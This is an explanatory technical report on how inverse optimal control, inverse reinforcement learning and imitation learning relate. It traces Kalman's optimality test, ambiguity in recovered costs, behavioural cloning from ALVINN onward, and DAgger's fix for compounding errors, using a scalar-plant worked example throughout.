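# Inverse optimal control, inverse reinforcement learning and imitation learning: how the methods are related

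## The three methods and one worked example

Inverse optimal control, inverse reinforcement learning and imitation learning are methods by which a machine learns from the observed behaviour of an expert, which may be a person, an animal or a working controller. The two inverse methods estimate the objective that the expert's behaviour optimises, either a reward to maximise or a cost to minimise (reversing the sign turns one into the other). Imitation learning aims to produce a controller that behaves like the expert, with or without estimating the objective. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) cites the control theorist Rudolf Kalman's 1964 work for inverse optimal control and the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 1998 work for inverse reinforcement learning. Only some authors treat those two names as synonyms.

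Most applications are in robotics, where an expert can often show a robot what to do more easily than an engineer can program the behaviour or score it with a formula. Biologists and psychologists use the inverse methods to model what a person or an animal is trying to achieve.

### States, actions and policies

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines the state of a system as a minimal set of variables that, together with all later inputs, determines how the system will evolve. For a car in city traffic, position, heading and speed may be enough, but a racing engineer would add variables for the tyres and suspension. An action is whatever the controller chooses, such as a steering angle. Control engineers call it an input or a control. In this report, x is the state and u is the action.

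The dynamics are the rule by which actions change the state. In continuous time the rule is usually a differential equation, dx/dt = f(x, u). In discrete time it is often a probability p(x′ | x, u) of moving to state x′ after taking action u in state x. Control engineers call the system being controlled the plant. A policy, or control law, assigns each state either an action or a probability π(u | x) for each action. Running a policy from a starting state produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions.

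Computer scientists usually put these pieces together as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the transition probabilities, a reward function R(x, u) and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the system got there. The value function of a policy is the total discounted reward that the policy collects on average from a given start:

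V(x) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(xₜ, uₜ) ], starting from x₀ = x.

A state can therefore pay nothing at once and still have a high value, because good states tend to follow it.

The occupancy measure describes the same policy without mentioning rewards. It is the number of visits that a policy makes to each pair of state and action, with later visits discounted. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, define it as

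ρ(x, u) = π(u | x) · Σₜ γᵗ P(xₜ = x).

Suppose a robot starts in a hallway, moves into the kitchen on its first step and stays there. With γ = 0.9, the hallway has weight 1 and the kitchen has weight 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. If each step in the kitchen earns a reward of 1 and the hallway earns nothing, the policy is worth 9 from the hallway. In general, the expected total reward is the sum of occupancy times reward over all state-action pairs. The occupancy measure also determines the policy, because dividing ρ(x, u) by the total for state x gives the probability of action u there. By a theorem that Ho and Ermon cite, no other policy has the same measure. A learner whose occupancy measure equals the expert's will therefore earn the same expected total reward as the expert under any reward function.

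### From objective to policy

Optimal control and reinforcement learning are forward problems. Both start from an objective and end with a policy.

In optimal control, an engineer writes down a model of the dynamics, the limits on states and inputs, and a cost, typically a running cost added up over time plus a cost on the final state. A solver then looks for the inputs that give the lowest total cost within those limits. In one example from Gammelli and colleagues, a racing car must finish a lap in the least time without leaving the track. The cost doesn't include comfort, so the solution drives at full throttle and steers at the physical limits.

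The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is the case with a clean solution. The dynamics are linear, dx/dt = Ax + Bu, and the cost is quadratic, the integral of xᵀQx + uᵀRu over an infinite horizon. The matrix Q sets the price of deviating from zero and R the price of effort. The optimal policy is then a fixed linear feedback, u = −Kx, with K = R⁻¹BᵀP, where P solves the algebraic Riccati equation

AᵀP + PA − PBR⁻¹BᵀP + Q = 0.

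This works if the inputs can stabilise the plant and any unstable motion affects the cost. The solution is then unique, and the controlled system is guaranteed to settle back to zero.

Reinforcement learning has the same aim, stated as a reward, but it usually does not assume that the dynamics are known. The learner tries actions, observes the state and reward that follow, and uses them to improve its policy. Some algorithms also learn a model of the dynamics.

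### From behaviour to objective, or straight to a policy

*Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2018) describes the inverse problem as reverse engineering the cost function from optimal trajectories or inputs, with the dynamics known. For the continuous-time LQR, *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018) solves for the cost matrices given the plant matrices A and B and the expert's feedback law. The corresponding task in a Markov decision process is inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, state as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. As Arora and Doshi (2018) explain in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a reinforcement learner works out a policy from states, actions and rewards, while an inverse learner works out the reward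 from the expert's states and actions. In the classical version, the inverse learner also knows the transition probabilities.

Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to fit a function, such as a linear map or a neural network, to the expert's records so that it predicts the expert's action from the state. It does not estimate the expert's objective, and in its basic form it requires no model of the dynamics and no further interaction with the plant.

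Apprenticeship learning has a looser target than either. The learner must do as well as the expert under the expert's objective, which it does not know. Ho and Ermon express this with a class C of candidate costs:

minimise over policies π: the maximum, over costs c in C, of E_π[c] − E_expert[c].

The difference on the right is how much the learner's expected cost exceeds the expert's. Any cost in C might be the true one, so the learner minimizes the largest excess across all of them. If it reduces this to zero and the true cost is in C, it performs at least as well as the expert. The learner doesn't need to identify the true cost, though many algorithms produce a candidate as they run.

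| Method | Takes in | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal control | An objective and the dynamics | A policy or a trajectory |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards observed while acting; usually no known dynamics | A policy |
| Inverse optimal control | A control law or trajectories, and the dynamics | An objective |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | A policy or demonstrations, and usually the rest of the Markov decision process | A reward function |
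| Behavioural cloning | Pairs of state and action | A policy |
| Apprenticeship learning | Demonstrations, a class of possible objectives, and the dynamics or a chance to act | A policy about as good as the expert's, often with an objective |

### An expert with one number to set

A plant with a single state variable is enough to compare the methods. Let x be the deviation of some quantity from its set point, with dynamics

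dx/dt = ax + u.

If a is positive, a deviation left alone grows. The cost is the integral over time of qx² + ru², with q and r both positive, and the expert uses the feedback u = −kx. The gain k is how hard the expert pushes back against a given deviation.

Putting A = a, B = 1, Q = q and R = r into the Riccati equation gives

2ap − p²/r + q = 0, with k = p/r.

Replace p by rk and divide by r, and what remains is a formula for the objective in terms of the behaviour:

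q/r = k² − 2ak.

The same equation also solves the forward problem, which is to find k given a and q/r. The equation has two roots, and only k = a + √(a² + q/r) stabilises the plant.

If a = 1 and the expert's gain is k = 3, the formula gives q/r = 9 − 6 = 3. The expert behaves as if a unit of squared deviation counted three times as much as a unit of squared effort. The weights (q, r) = (3, 1) fit, and so do (6, 2), because doubling both doubles the cost of every trajectory without changing their ranking, so no amount of data on this expert could distinguish the two. The usual remedy is to fix r in advance. *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier studies mainly took the control cost matrix as given and recovered only the state cost; its own methods reconstruct both. With more state variables, the ambiguity can go beyond scale.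 *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators* (Zhang and Ringh, 2023) proves for its version of the LQR that identifying the cost is in general ill-posed, even though the gain computed from the estimated cost converges to the expert's as data accumulate.

Behavioural cloning of the same expert regresses u on x. If the records show deviations of 2, 1 and 0.5 with actions of −6, −3 and −1.5, the least-squares slope is −3 and the clone's gain is 3. The calculation doesn't use a or the form of the cost, but it does use the actions, which a recording may lack. Osa and colleagues give the example of kinesthetic teaching, in which a person guides the robot's arm by hand and the inputs that would produce the motion often go unobserved. In the worked example, a learner who knows a could calculate the missing actions from u = dx/dt − ax.

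An apprentice could work by matching two of the expert's totals, the squared deviation and the squared effort, each integrated over the whole run. Starting at x = 1, the expert's plant obeys dx/dt = −2x, so the deviation decays as e^(−2t) and the totals are 1/4 and 9/4. Any policy with the same totals has the same cost as the expert's, whatever the values of q and r. Among linear policies with gain k, the total squared deviation is 1/(2(k − 1)), which equals 1/4 only at k = 3.

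On the original plant, then, all the methods produce the same controller, and recovering the cost function gives no advantage. Ho and Ermon raise this objection to inverse reinforcement learning in general. They question why a learner that only needs to act like the expert should recover a cost function, since doing so takes a lot of computation and still doesn't tell the learner which actions to take.

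### The same expert on a different plant

Even an exact copy of a competent expert's controller can become unstable when the dynamics change. Suppose a rises from 1 to 4 but the expert's goal stays the same. The clone still applies u = −3x, so the plant now obeys dx/dt = 4x − 3x = x, and deviations grow by a factor of about 2.7 in every unit of time.

The recovered cost still has q/r = 3. Solving the forward problem again with a = 4 gives

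k = 4 + √(16 + 3) = 4 + √19, about 8.36,

and the plant obeys dx/dt = −√19 x, or roughly −4.36x, which is stable. It is also what the expert would do on the new plant, if the expert's objective really has this form.

Matching the expert's totals also fails when a = 4. Any gain that stabilises the plant from x = 1 uses at least 8 units of squared effort, whereas the expert used 2.25 on the easier plant. An apprentice therefore needs an objective to decide which totals to give up.

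Smaller changes in a do less damage. At a = 2 the clone is still stable, but its cost from a start at x = 1 (with q = 3 and r = 1) is 6, about 29 per cent higher than the cost of 4.65 under the re-optimised gain, which is also 4.65. At a = 3 the clone holds a deviation constant, and at larger values of a the deviation grows.

The main reason for wanting the objective is that it can still be used when the environment or the learner changes. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell's claim that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Arora and Doshi argue that even a slight change in the environment, such as a different level of noise in the transitions, is likely to make a learned policy unusable, while the reward carries over. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly. If it clones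 the expert's behavior, it learns to turn right at a particular junction but doesn't know what to do at junctions the expert never visited. If it learns the expert's preference for high speed limits and few stop signs, it can plan a new route. The learner may also differ from the expert, since a robot rarely has the same body as the person it watches.

Osa and colleagues are more cautious, and the example supports their caution. They say a policy learned through a reward is valid as long as the estimated reward represents the desired behaviour, and a cloned policy is valid as long as the map from states to actions is. Which is safer depends on the task. The scalar learner was helped a great deal by being given the correct value of a both before and after the change. If it had used a = 0.5 when observing the expert, the formula would have returned q/r = 6 instead of 3, and the recorded pairs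 of state and action, each from a single moment, would not have revealed the error.

The example's most important assumption was that the learner had the right form of cost. An expert who minimised 5x² + 2xu + u² would also use a gain of 3 at a = 1, so the learner would recover the same ratio as before. At a = 4, however, that expert would use a gain of 4 + √13, about 7.61. The learner's gain of 8.36 would stabilise the plant but would not match the expert's. Sometimes a wrong form is easier to detect. A gain of 1.5 stabilises the plant at a = 1, but the formula then gives q/r = −0.75, and no pair of positive weights makes that controller optimal.

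## 1963 to the 1990s: control theory asks what a given controller optimises

Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming in the 1950s to find an optimal policy by working backwards from the end of a task. The best action at each state is the one with the smallest sum of its immediate cost and the least cost still to come. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) took the optimal policy and the constraints as given, asked which cost functions lead to that policy, and found methods for solving some simple cases.

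The question of what a given controller optimises has too many answers unless it is narrowed. A cost of zero for every action makes every policy optimal, and an engineer can construct a cost under which an unstable controller is optimal. Rudolf Kalman narrowed the question in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964), and later writers usually trace inverse optimal control to that paper. For instance, *Inverse optimal control problem in the non autonomous linear-quadratic case* (2024) credits Kalman with first stating and treating the problem for plants that do not change over time.

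Kalman was interested in design. Engineers of the time often chose the weights in a quadratic cost by trial and error, solving for the controller and changing the weights until the response looked good, so the real criterion was their own judgement. Being optimal under one arbitrary cost was little reason to value a controller, but a controller that was optimal under no reasonable cost might be flawed. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, quote Kalman's hope of finding "general properties shared by all optimal control laws".

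### Kalman's test

Kalman assumed a single-input linear plant with constant coefficients, a constant linear control law u = −Kx, and a quadratic cost. The controller can measure every state variable. To exclude degenerate cases, he also required the plant to be controllable, meaning that some input can take it from any state to any other in a finite time, and the control law to be observable, meaning that every change in the state eventually shows up in the feedback signal.

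The result concerns a quantity called the return difference. Imagine cutting the feedback loop at the plant's input and sending in a sine wave of size 1 and frequency ω. The wave passes through the plant and the controller and comes back to the other side of the cut with a new size and phase, which the complex number −L(iω) records, where

L(iω) = K(iωI − A)⁻¹B.

The return difference is the wave sent minus the wave returned, or 1 + L(iω). Kalman proved that a stable control law is optimal for some quadratic cost, with no negative weight on any deviation, exactly when

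|1 + L(iω)| ≥ 1 at every frequency ω.

Closing the loop divides the effect of a small variation in the components by the return difference. The inequality therefore means that feedback never increases these effects, which is how Obermayer and Muckler paraphrase the theorem.

One half of the proof is short. Set r = 1 and write the state cost as Q = HᵀH, which is possible whenever no deviation has a negative cost. The Riccati equation then rearranges into

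|1 + L(iω)|² = 1 + |H(iωI − A)⁻¹B|².

The last term is a squared length and can't be negative, so every optimal controller passes the test. Conversely, suppose that a stable controller passes. Then the left-hand side minus 1 is nonnegative at every frequency, and a standard factorisation turns it into a squared length of the same form, which gives H and therefore a cost.

For the scalar plant dx/dt = ax + u with gain k, the loop is L(iω) = k/(iω − a), so

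|1 + L(iω)|² = (ω² + (k − a)²) / (ω² + a²).

This is at least 1 when (k − a)² ≥ a². With a = 1, a gain must exceed 1 to stabilise the plant, and among those gains the inequality holds only for k ≥ 2. An engineer has to check stability separately, because a gain of −1 also satisfies the inequality but pushes the plant further from zero.

| Gain k, with a = 1 | Size of the return difference at ω = 0 | Total squared deviation from x = 1 | Total squared effort | Implied q/r |
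|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.25 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 3 |

The table shows more directly why no positive weights can explain a gain of 1.5. A gain of 2 leaves half as much squared deviation and also uses less effort, because with a gain of 1.5 the deviation persists and the controller has to keep working against it. The gain of 2 is therefore better whatever positive weights an expert puts on deviation and effort. It is also the boundary case, where only effort is weighted and the best controller is the one that stabilises the plant with the least effort.

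Kalman's inequality also implies a general property of the kind he was looking for. Any controller that satisfies it keeps the plant stable even if the actuator delivers a constant multiple of the intended effort, provided that multiple is above one half. On this plant, a gain of 3 still stabilises when halved to 1.5, whereas a gain of 1.5 halved to 0.75 lets the deviation grow.

The threshold of 1 applies only in continuous time. *Inverse optimal control problem for linear discrete-time systems* gives a criterion for single-input plants in discrete time and discusses how the two settings differ. In discrete time, an optimal controller's return difference can fall somewhat below 1 because the controller cannot react until the next step.

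### What does a human operator minimise?

Obermayer and Muckler, working at the Bunker-Ramo Corporation under a NASA contract, applied the theory to people within a year of Kalman's paper. Psychologists and engineers had spent the 1950s measuring how a human operator tracks a target. In the usual task, the operator sees only the present error on a display and moves a control to cancel it. Duane McRuer and Ezra Krendel had concluded in 1957 that the operator optimises "to some internal criterion", but said they would find it hard to specify the optimum.

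Earlier studies had guessed a criterion and compared people's performance with it. Roig (1962) compared an operator with a linear controller that minimised the root-mean-square error. The operator performed about as well overall as a heavily constrained version of the controller, though their moment-to-moment records differed. Leonard (1960) used a computer to vary the parameters of fitted operator models to see whether other settings would track better, and concluded that trained people often come close to the minimum mean-square error. The exception was aileron control in a simulated F-80 aircraft, where the subject controlled the ailerons loosely and concentrated on pitch. Mean-square aileron error is a poor description of the objective of someone who trades one error against another in this way.

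Obermayer and Muckler wanted to calculate the criterion instead of guessing it. They used linear operator models that other researchers had already fitted, rather than collecting new tracking data. They combined each model with the equations of the device under control and treated the result as a constant feedback law. They then used the Riccati equation in reverse, starting from the feedback law and solving a set of linear equations by computer to find the weights.

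There were more unknowns than equations. To get a single answer, they set the effort weight to 1, the usual way to fix the scale, and made Q diagonal, so the cost contained squares of the state variables but no products of different ones. They also removed the operator's reaction delay from the models because they assumed it was not part of the attempt to track well. Every model would have failed Kalman's test with the delay included, because a delay shifts the phase of the returning wave more as the frequency rises. At some frequencies the wave comes back in step with the wave sent, and the difference between them falls below 1.

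Their simplest case has an operator who responds to the error with static gain K₁ and a lag of time constant T₁, moving a control that has no dynamics of its own. Rearranged, this becomes the stable plant dx/dt = −ax + u with feedback u = −Kx, where a = 1/T₁ and K = K₁/T₁. The weight on squared error is

Q = K(K + 2a).

This is the scalar formula q/r = k² − 2ak with the sign of a reversed. Since the plant is stable, any positive gain gives a positive weight, so the test rules out no operator. When K is large compared with a, the weight is roughly K², and K is the product of the operator's gain and bandwidth. An operator with a fixed objective should therefore keep that product about constant as the target's motion changes. Elkind and Forgie had reported this pattern in 1959 for one family of target motions, and Obermayer and Muckler found it encouraging.

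The calculated weights were less encouraging, because they varied widely between conditions. In one of Elkind's conditions, the fitted operator had K₁ = 0.71 and a = 1.885, which gives a weight of about 6.8; in another, K₁ = 1.05 and a = 12.6 give about 507. If these weights measured a stable preference, the same kind of error on the same kind of task would have mattered more than seventy times as much in the second condition as in the first. Obermayer and Muckler themselves found "little consistency" in their results.

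Some weights came out negative for devices with their own dynamics, as if the operator preferred larger errors. In Adams's data, where the operator's control set the device's speed, the weight on the third state variable was negative in all eight cases.

Obermayer and Muckler offered several explanations. The samples were very small, generally one subject per condition, and each investigator had chosen a different form of model to fit. The operators' real cost function might not have been quadratic, so someone minimising absolute error could look non-optimal under a method that assumes a quadratic cost. The explanation they examined most closely was that the models with negative weights fed back only some of the state variables, which breaks one of Kalman's conditions.

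A cart with friction shows why this matters. Let x₁ be its position and x₂ its velocity, with dx₂/dt = −cx₂ + u and feedback u = −k₁x₁ − k₂x₂. With r = 1 and a diagonal Q, the Riccati equation gives

weight on position = k₁², weight on velocity = k₂² + 2ck₂ − 2k₁.

If the fitted model has no response to velocity, then k₂ = 0 and the velocity weight is −2k₁, which is negative for every positive k₁. The same thing happened with Adams's data, where the third weight equals minus twice the model's gain in all eight cases, to within rounding. The sign followed from the form of the model chosen for the fit, so it would have been the same for any subject.

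Perhaps the operators did respond to the missing variable, but the measurements were too coarse to detect it. Obermayer and Muckler tested this explanation on one model by adding a response to a further state variable and increasing it until the calculation gave an acceptable cost function. A moderate response was enough, without changing the other constants. Alternatively, the operators might have been estimating variables they could not see. In that case, the optimal controller includes a filter, which the 1965 method could not account for.

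The experiments also had vague instructions, which usually implied that subjects should minimise error but set no penalty on effort or on the rate at which the error changed. Subjects who filled this gap in their own ways would have had different objectives, and Obermayer and Muckler complained of people "doing various different tasks at their own whimsy". The scatter in the weights could therefore have correctly reflected differences in the subjects' aims. Obermayer and Muckler's data could not distinguish this possibility from a wrong cost function or a poor model.

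### Many costs for one controller

Making Q diagonal was a matter of convenience, and it hid a good deal of freedom. Yokoyama (1969), in *The Inverse Problem of the Optimal Regulator*, reviews an example by Suga that amounts to the cart without friction (c = 0) and with gains k₁ = 1 and k₂ = √3. The formulas above give a weight of 1 on both squared position and squared velocity. Suga found that the same controller is optimal for

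x₁² + αx₁x₂ + x₂² + u²

with any real number α. The reason is that velocity is the rate of change of position, so x₁x₂ is half the rate of change of x₁². Its integral over a run that ends at zero is −x₁(0)²/2, which depends only on where the cart started. No controller can affect that amount, so adding it to the cost cannot change which controller is best.

If the weights may vary with time, the costs can look very different. Another of Suga's examples is

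x₂² − 2t·x₁x₂ + u²,

which has no term in squared position at all. Yet integrating by parts shows that it gives every run that settles quickly enough exactly the same total as x₁² + x₂² + u². Someone reading the weights as a list of what the expert cares about would draw opposite conclusions about position from two costs that agree on every such run.

Yokoyama objected that such examples tend to be unrealistic because a penalty for bad regulation should not be negative, as the time-varying one is whenever t·x₁x₂ is large enough. Ruling out negative penalties removes many of the alternatives. Yokoyama proved that, for a controllable linear plant with linear feedback and a quadratic effort cost, a nonnegative polynomial state cost must be quadratic. In the cart example, any α between −2 and 2 gives a nonnegative cost, so the cost is still not unique.

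The same freedom weakens one part of the NASA evidence. If x₂ is the rate of change of x₁, and x₃ is the rate of change of x₂, integrating by parts turns −x₂² into x₁x₃, apart from an amount fixed by the starting state. The diagonal cost x₁² − x₂² + x₃² seems to reward x₂, but it ranks controllers exactly as x₁² + x₁x₃ + x₃² does, which is never negative. A negative weight on a middle variable therefore doesn't show that the operator failed to optimise a sensible cost, because the weight may be negative only because Q had to be diagonal.

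With several inputs, R and K are both matrices, and a new restriction appears. An optimal controller satisfies RK = BᵀP, where P is the symmetric matrix in the Riccati equation. Multiplying by B on the right gives

RKB = BᵀPB.

The right-hand side is symmetric, so the left-hand side must be too. With one input, both sides are single numbers, so the condition holds automatically and doesn't appear in Kalman's theorem.

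Two copies of the scalar plant with a = 1, each with its own input, illustrate the restriction. Suppose the expert uses u₁ = −3x₁ − x₂ and u₂ = x₁ − 3x₂. Each input applies the earlier gain of 3 to its own deviation and adds a cross term that depends on the other deviation. The state spirals in to zero, so the controlled plant is stable. Here B is the identity matrix, so RK has to be symmetric, which requires R₁₁ = −R₂₂. But R₁₁ and R₂₂ are the weights on the two inputs and must both be positive, so the cross terms make this expert non-optimal for every cost of the form xᵀQx + uᵀRu.

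Antony Jameson and Eliezer Kreindler gave the general answer in *Inverse Problem of Linear Optimal Control* (1973). A positive R and a P with no negative eigenvalues exist exactly when KB has as many independent real eigenvectors as there are inputs, no negative eigenvalues, and the same rank as K. Their method also constructs every equivalent cost. For each R and P that satisfy RK = BᵀP, the state cost is

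Q = KᵀRK − PA − AᵀP.

Q can include negative costs even when P satisfies the conditions. In the scalar example with k = 1.5 and r = 1, P is 1.5 and satisfies them, but Q is −0.75.

*A Note on the General Inverse Problem of Optimal Control Theory* (Casti, 1974) shows how much of Q remains undetermined once R is fixed. The equation RK = BᵀP determines P completely only if the plant has as many independent inputs as state variables. Real machines usually have fewer inputs, since one motor often controls both a position and a velocity. The scalar plant has one input for its one state, so fixing r was enough to determine q.

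A year before their general answer, Kreindler and Jameson (1972) had shown that the restriction on the form of the cost decides whether a controller counts as optimal at all. If the cost may include products of state and action, every linear feedback law is optimal. The simplest such cost is (u + Kx)ᵀ(u + Kx), which is zero when the controller does exactly what K prescribes and positive otherwise. For the scalar gain of 1.5 it expands to

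u² + 3xu + 2.25x²,

so the controller that failed Kalman's test passes once the analyst admits the middle term. The sideways-pushing expert passes too. They went further and showed that if the cost may also include derivatives of the control, even controllers with internal dynamics of their own are optimal, provided they are smooth enough. A class of costs as wide as this cannot tell an analyst whether an expert optimises anything, since no linear controller could count as evidence against it. Kalman's narrower class does exclude some controllers, and the price is that an expert with a perfectly coherent objective outside the class may fail.

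### Inverse optimality as a design method

Casti studied the inverse problem to help design controllers, not to learn from observing anyone. A designer wants a controller that is light, cheap and simple to build, and two control laws may need very different hardware. The designer could therefore start from a simple law and work out which cost functions it minimises, hoping that one of them is close to the machine's purpose. From the 1970s on, control theorists developed this idea into a second meaning of inverse optimal control, in which a designer chooses the controller and its cost function together.

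The method rests on the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, the continuous-time form of dynamic programming. Take a plant with one state and one input, dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, and a running cost l(x) + ru². Let V(x) be the least total cost still to come from state x. The equation is

minimum over u of [ l(x) + ru² + V′(x)(f(x) + g(x)u) ] = 0.

Under the best action, the cost incurred at each instant equals the decrease in the remaining cost. In the forward problem, l is known and V is not, and Yokoyama notes that no general method exists for solving the equation. It can be solved only for a few restricted classes of problem.

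The designer avoids this difficulty by choosing V first. V must be a Lyapunov function, that is, a function that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and falling along every path of the controlled plant. If such a function exists, the plant must settle at the target. The minimisation over u then gives the control law from the slope of V, and substituting that law back into the equation gives the state cost:

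u = −g(x)V′(x)/(2r), l(x) = −V′(x)f(x) + (g(x)V′(x))²/(4r).

Both steps need only differentiation and arithmetic. Thau had already given a formula of this kind for the state cost in 1967, for nonlinear plants and a wider range of effort costs.

We can check this on the scalar example with a = 1, f(x) = x, g = 1 and r = 1. If V = 3x², its slope is 6x, so the control law is u = −3x and the state cost is −6x² + 9x² = 3x². The gain and the weight match those in the worked example.

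Adding −x³ to the plant gives dx/dt = x − x³ + u. The new term helps the controller by pulling large deviations back towards zero. The same V gives the same control law, u = −3x, but the state cost becomes 3x² + 6x⁴. The 6x⁴ comes from solving the equation for the state cost that makes the chosen V the true cost still to come. The designer didn't choose it as an extra penalty on large deviations.

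Not every Lyapunov function V gives a positive state cost. On the original scalar plant, V = cx² gives a gain of c and a state cost of (c² − 2c)x², which is positive only if c is greater than 2. With c = 1.5, V is still a valid Lyapunov function and the plant is stable, but the state cost has the same negative weight seen earlier, −0.75.

One remedy is to double the control law. If u = −gV′/(2r) makes V fall along every path, then the doubled law is optimal for a positive state cost equal to twice the rate at which V fell under the original law. For example, a gain of 1.5 makes V fall at a rate of 1.5x², and the doubled gain of 3 is optimal for a state cost of 3x². On this plant, doubling any gain that meets the condition for stability, k > 1, gives a gain that meets Kalman's condition for optimality with a positive state weight, k > 2.

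Moylan and Anderson (1973) extended Kalman's return-difference result to nonlinear plants and showed that optimal nonlinear controllers also tolerate errors in the strength of their actuators. This tolerance is a major benefit of the method. Cancelling a plant's nonlinear terms is another common way to stabilise it, but a controller that cancels the −x³ term above spends effort removing a force that already helps stabilise the plant, and it may fail if the model of that force is slightly wrong.

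Freeman and Kokotović (1996) added disturbances to the problem. The controller minimises a cost while an imagined opponent chooses the disturbance to maximise it. They proved that every suitable Lyapunov function solves some meaningful game of this kind, so a designer can get the guarantees of the game's optimal strategy without solving for it. Krstić and Li (1998) did the same for plants in which the size of a disturbance must limit the deviation it causes. Their construction multiplies a stabilising law by a factor of two or more, much as in the scalar case.

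The approach remains in use. In *Input and state constrained inverse optimal control with application to power networks*, Jouini, Sun and colleagues start with a stabilising controller and its Lyapunov function, then design the cost so that the controller explicitly solves an optimal control problem with limits on inputs and states. The cost only has to be a sensible one for the controller to minimise, because there is no expert whose preferences it should match.

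## 1964 to 2026: copying an expert without recovering an objective

In 1964, the year Kalman asked what a given controller optimises, Bernard Widrow and F. W. Smith's *Pattern-Recognizing Control Systems* described a machine that learned to copy a controller. The task was to keep a pole upright on a moving cart. According to lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College, a working controller balanced the pole while a trainable element called an Adaline received the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Training adjusted the Adaline until it produced the right force on the cart.

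Widrow and Lehr (1990), in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*, explain that an Adaline multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the sum. The usual training rule adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the sum and the desired response. The weights therefore serve as the gains in a linear control law u = −Kx, and training finds them without a cost function for the control task.

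Tolat and Widrow later replaced the four measurements with pairs of 5-by-11-pixel images, 100 milliseconds apart. A single image shows the pole's angle but not how fast it is changing. A teacher supplied the direction of the force for each of 4,225 pairs, and an Adaline with 110 weights and a threshold was enough to balance the pole.

Dean Pomerleau applied the same idea to driving. His three-layer neural network, ALVINN, took images from a camera and a laser range finder and output the direction a vehicle should travel to follow the road (Pomerleau 1989, *ALVINN*). It was trained on simulated images but could follow real roads under some conditions. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau 1990) describes a version that learned from a human driver's steering in under five minutes and then drove a modified Chevrolet van at up to 20 miles per hour.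 According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, its input was 30 by 32 pixels and its training data was about five minutes of driving for each type of road.

The name "behavioural cloning" comes from work on human operators around 1990. In *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) modified a flight simulator to log a pilot's actions. An induction program turned the log into a decision tree, which is a branching series of tests on the state that ends in an action. The tree became the code of an autopilot. *Acquiring Control Knowledge from Examples* adds that three pilots each flew a simulated Cessna 150 through the same flight plan thirty times. The autopilot then had to fly a strictly defined plan by itself.

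### How one error leads to others

A clone's mistakes affect its next input. If it steers badly, it has to choose its next action from a different part of the road. This differs from ordinary supervised learning, where misreading one photograph doesn't make the next one harder to read.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much this can cost. Suppose that a task lasts T steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the clone disagrees with the expert with probability ε on the states that the expert visits. The chance that the clone departs from the expert at some point in a run is then at most Tε. Until it departs, it has lost nothing. Afterwards it may be in a state that no demonstration covers, where ε is no guide to its accuracy, and it can lose up to 1 at every remaining step. The expected loss is therefore at most

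Tε × T = T²ε.

One factor of T counts the chances to make a first mistake, and the other is the most that a mistake can cost.

The bound is tight up to a constant. For example, on a road along a ledge, a clone that makes one mistake falls off and incurs a loss of 1 for that step and every later one. With ε = 0.001, the expected loss is about 4.9 over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, so doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the loss. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected losses would be 0.1 and 0.2.

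*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes the same failure in a driving game and rules out the usual explanations. A linear function of the screen image could adequately predict the driver's steering. The clone's error on held-out examples was close to its error on the training data, so it had not just memorised the training data. More laps from the expert did not help, because a good driver stays near the middle of the road and provides almost no examples of returning from the edge. Pomerleau had already recognised the problem, and Bagnell credits the ALVINN work with several remedies, including synthetic training data and an emphasis on hard examples.

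### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed collecting the missing examples by letting the learner drive. Their algorithm, DAgger (dataset aggregation), begins with an ordinary clone. The clone drives, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. In the simplest version, the learner's actions control the vehicle, so its mistakes lead to the states where expert labels are needed. The algorithm adds the newly labelled states to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it and repeats.

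The analysis replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time. Compare a run in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert finishes with a run in which the learner acts for one step more. The two differ in expected cost only if the learner and the expert disagree at that extra step. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Adding up the T comparisons gives an expected loss of at most

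uTε,

where ε is now the rate of disagreement on the learner's own states.

How much this bound improves on T²ε depends on u. In the ledge example, even the expert cannot climb back, so u can be as large as T, which gives no improvement. For the scalar plant with a = 1, q = 3 and r = 1, the expert's remaining cost from a deviation x is 3x². A mistake that moves the plant from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.03 to the cost after the expert takes over, however long the run lasts.

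ε can also change, because the learner must now fit the expert's actions on a wider range of states, and its class of policies may contain none that fits them all. As Bagnell states the guarantee, either the supervised problem becomes too hard or one of the policies produced during training imitates well. The proof also requires a "no-regret" learning rule, one whose average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT.

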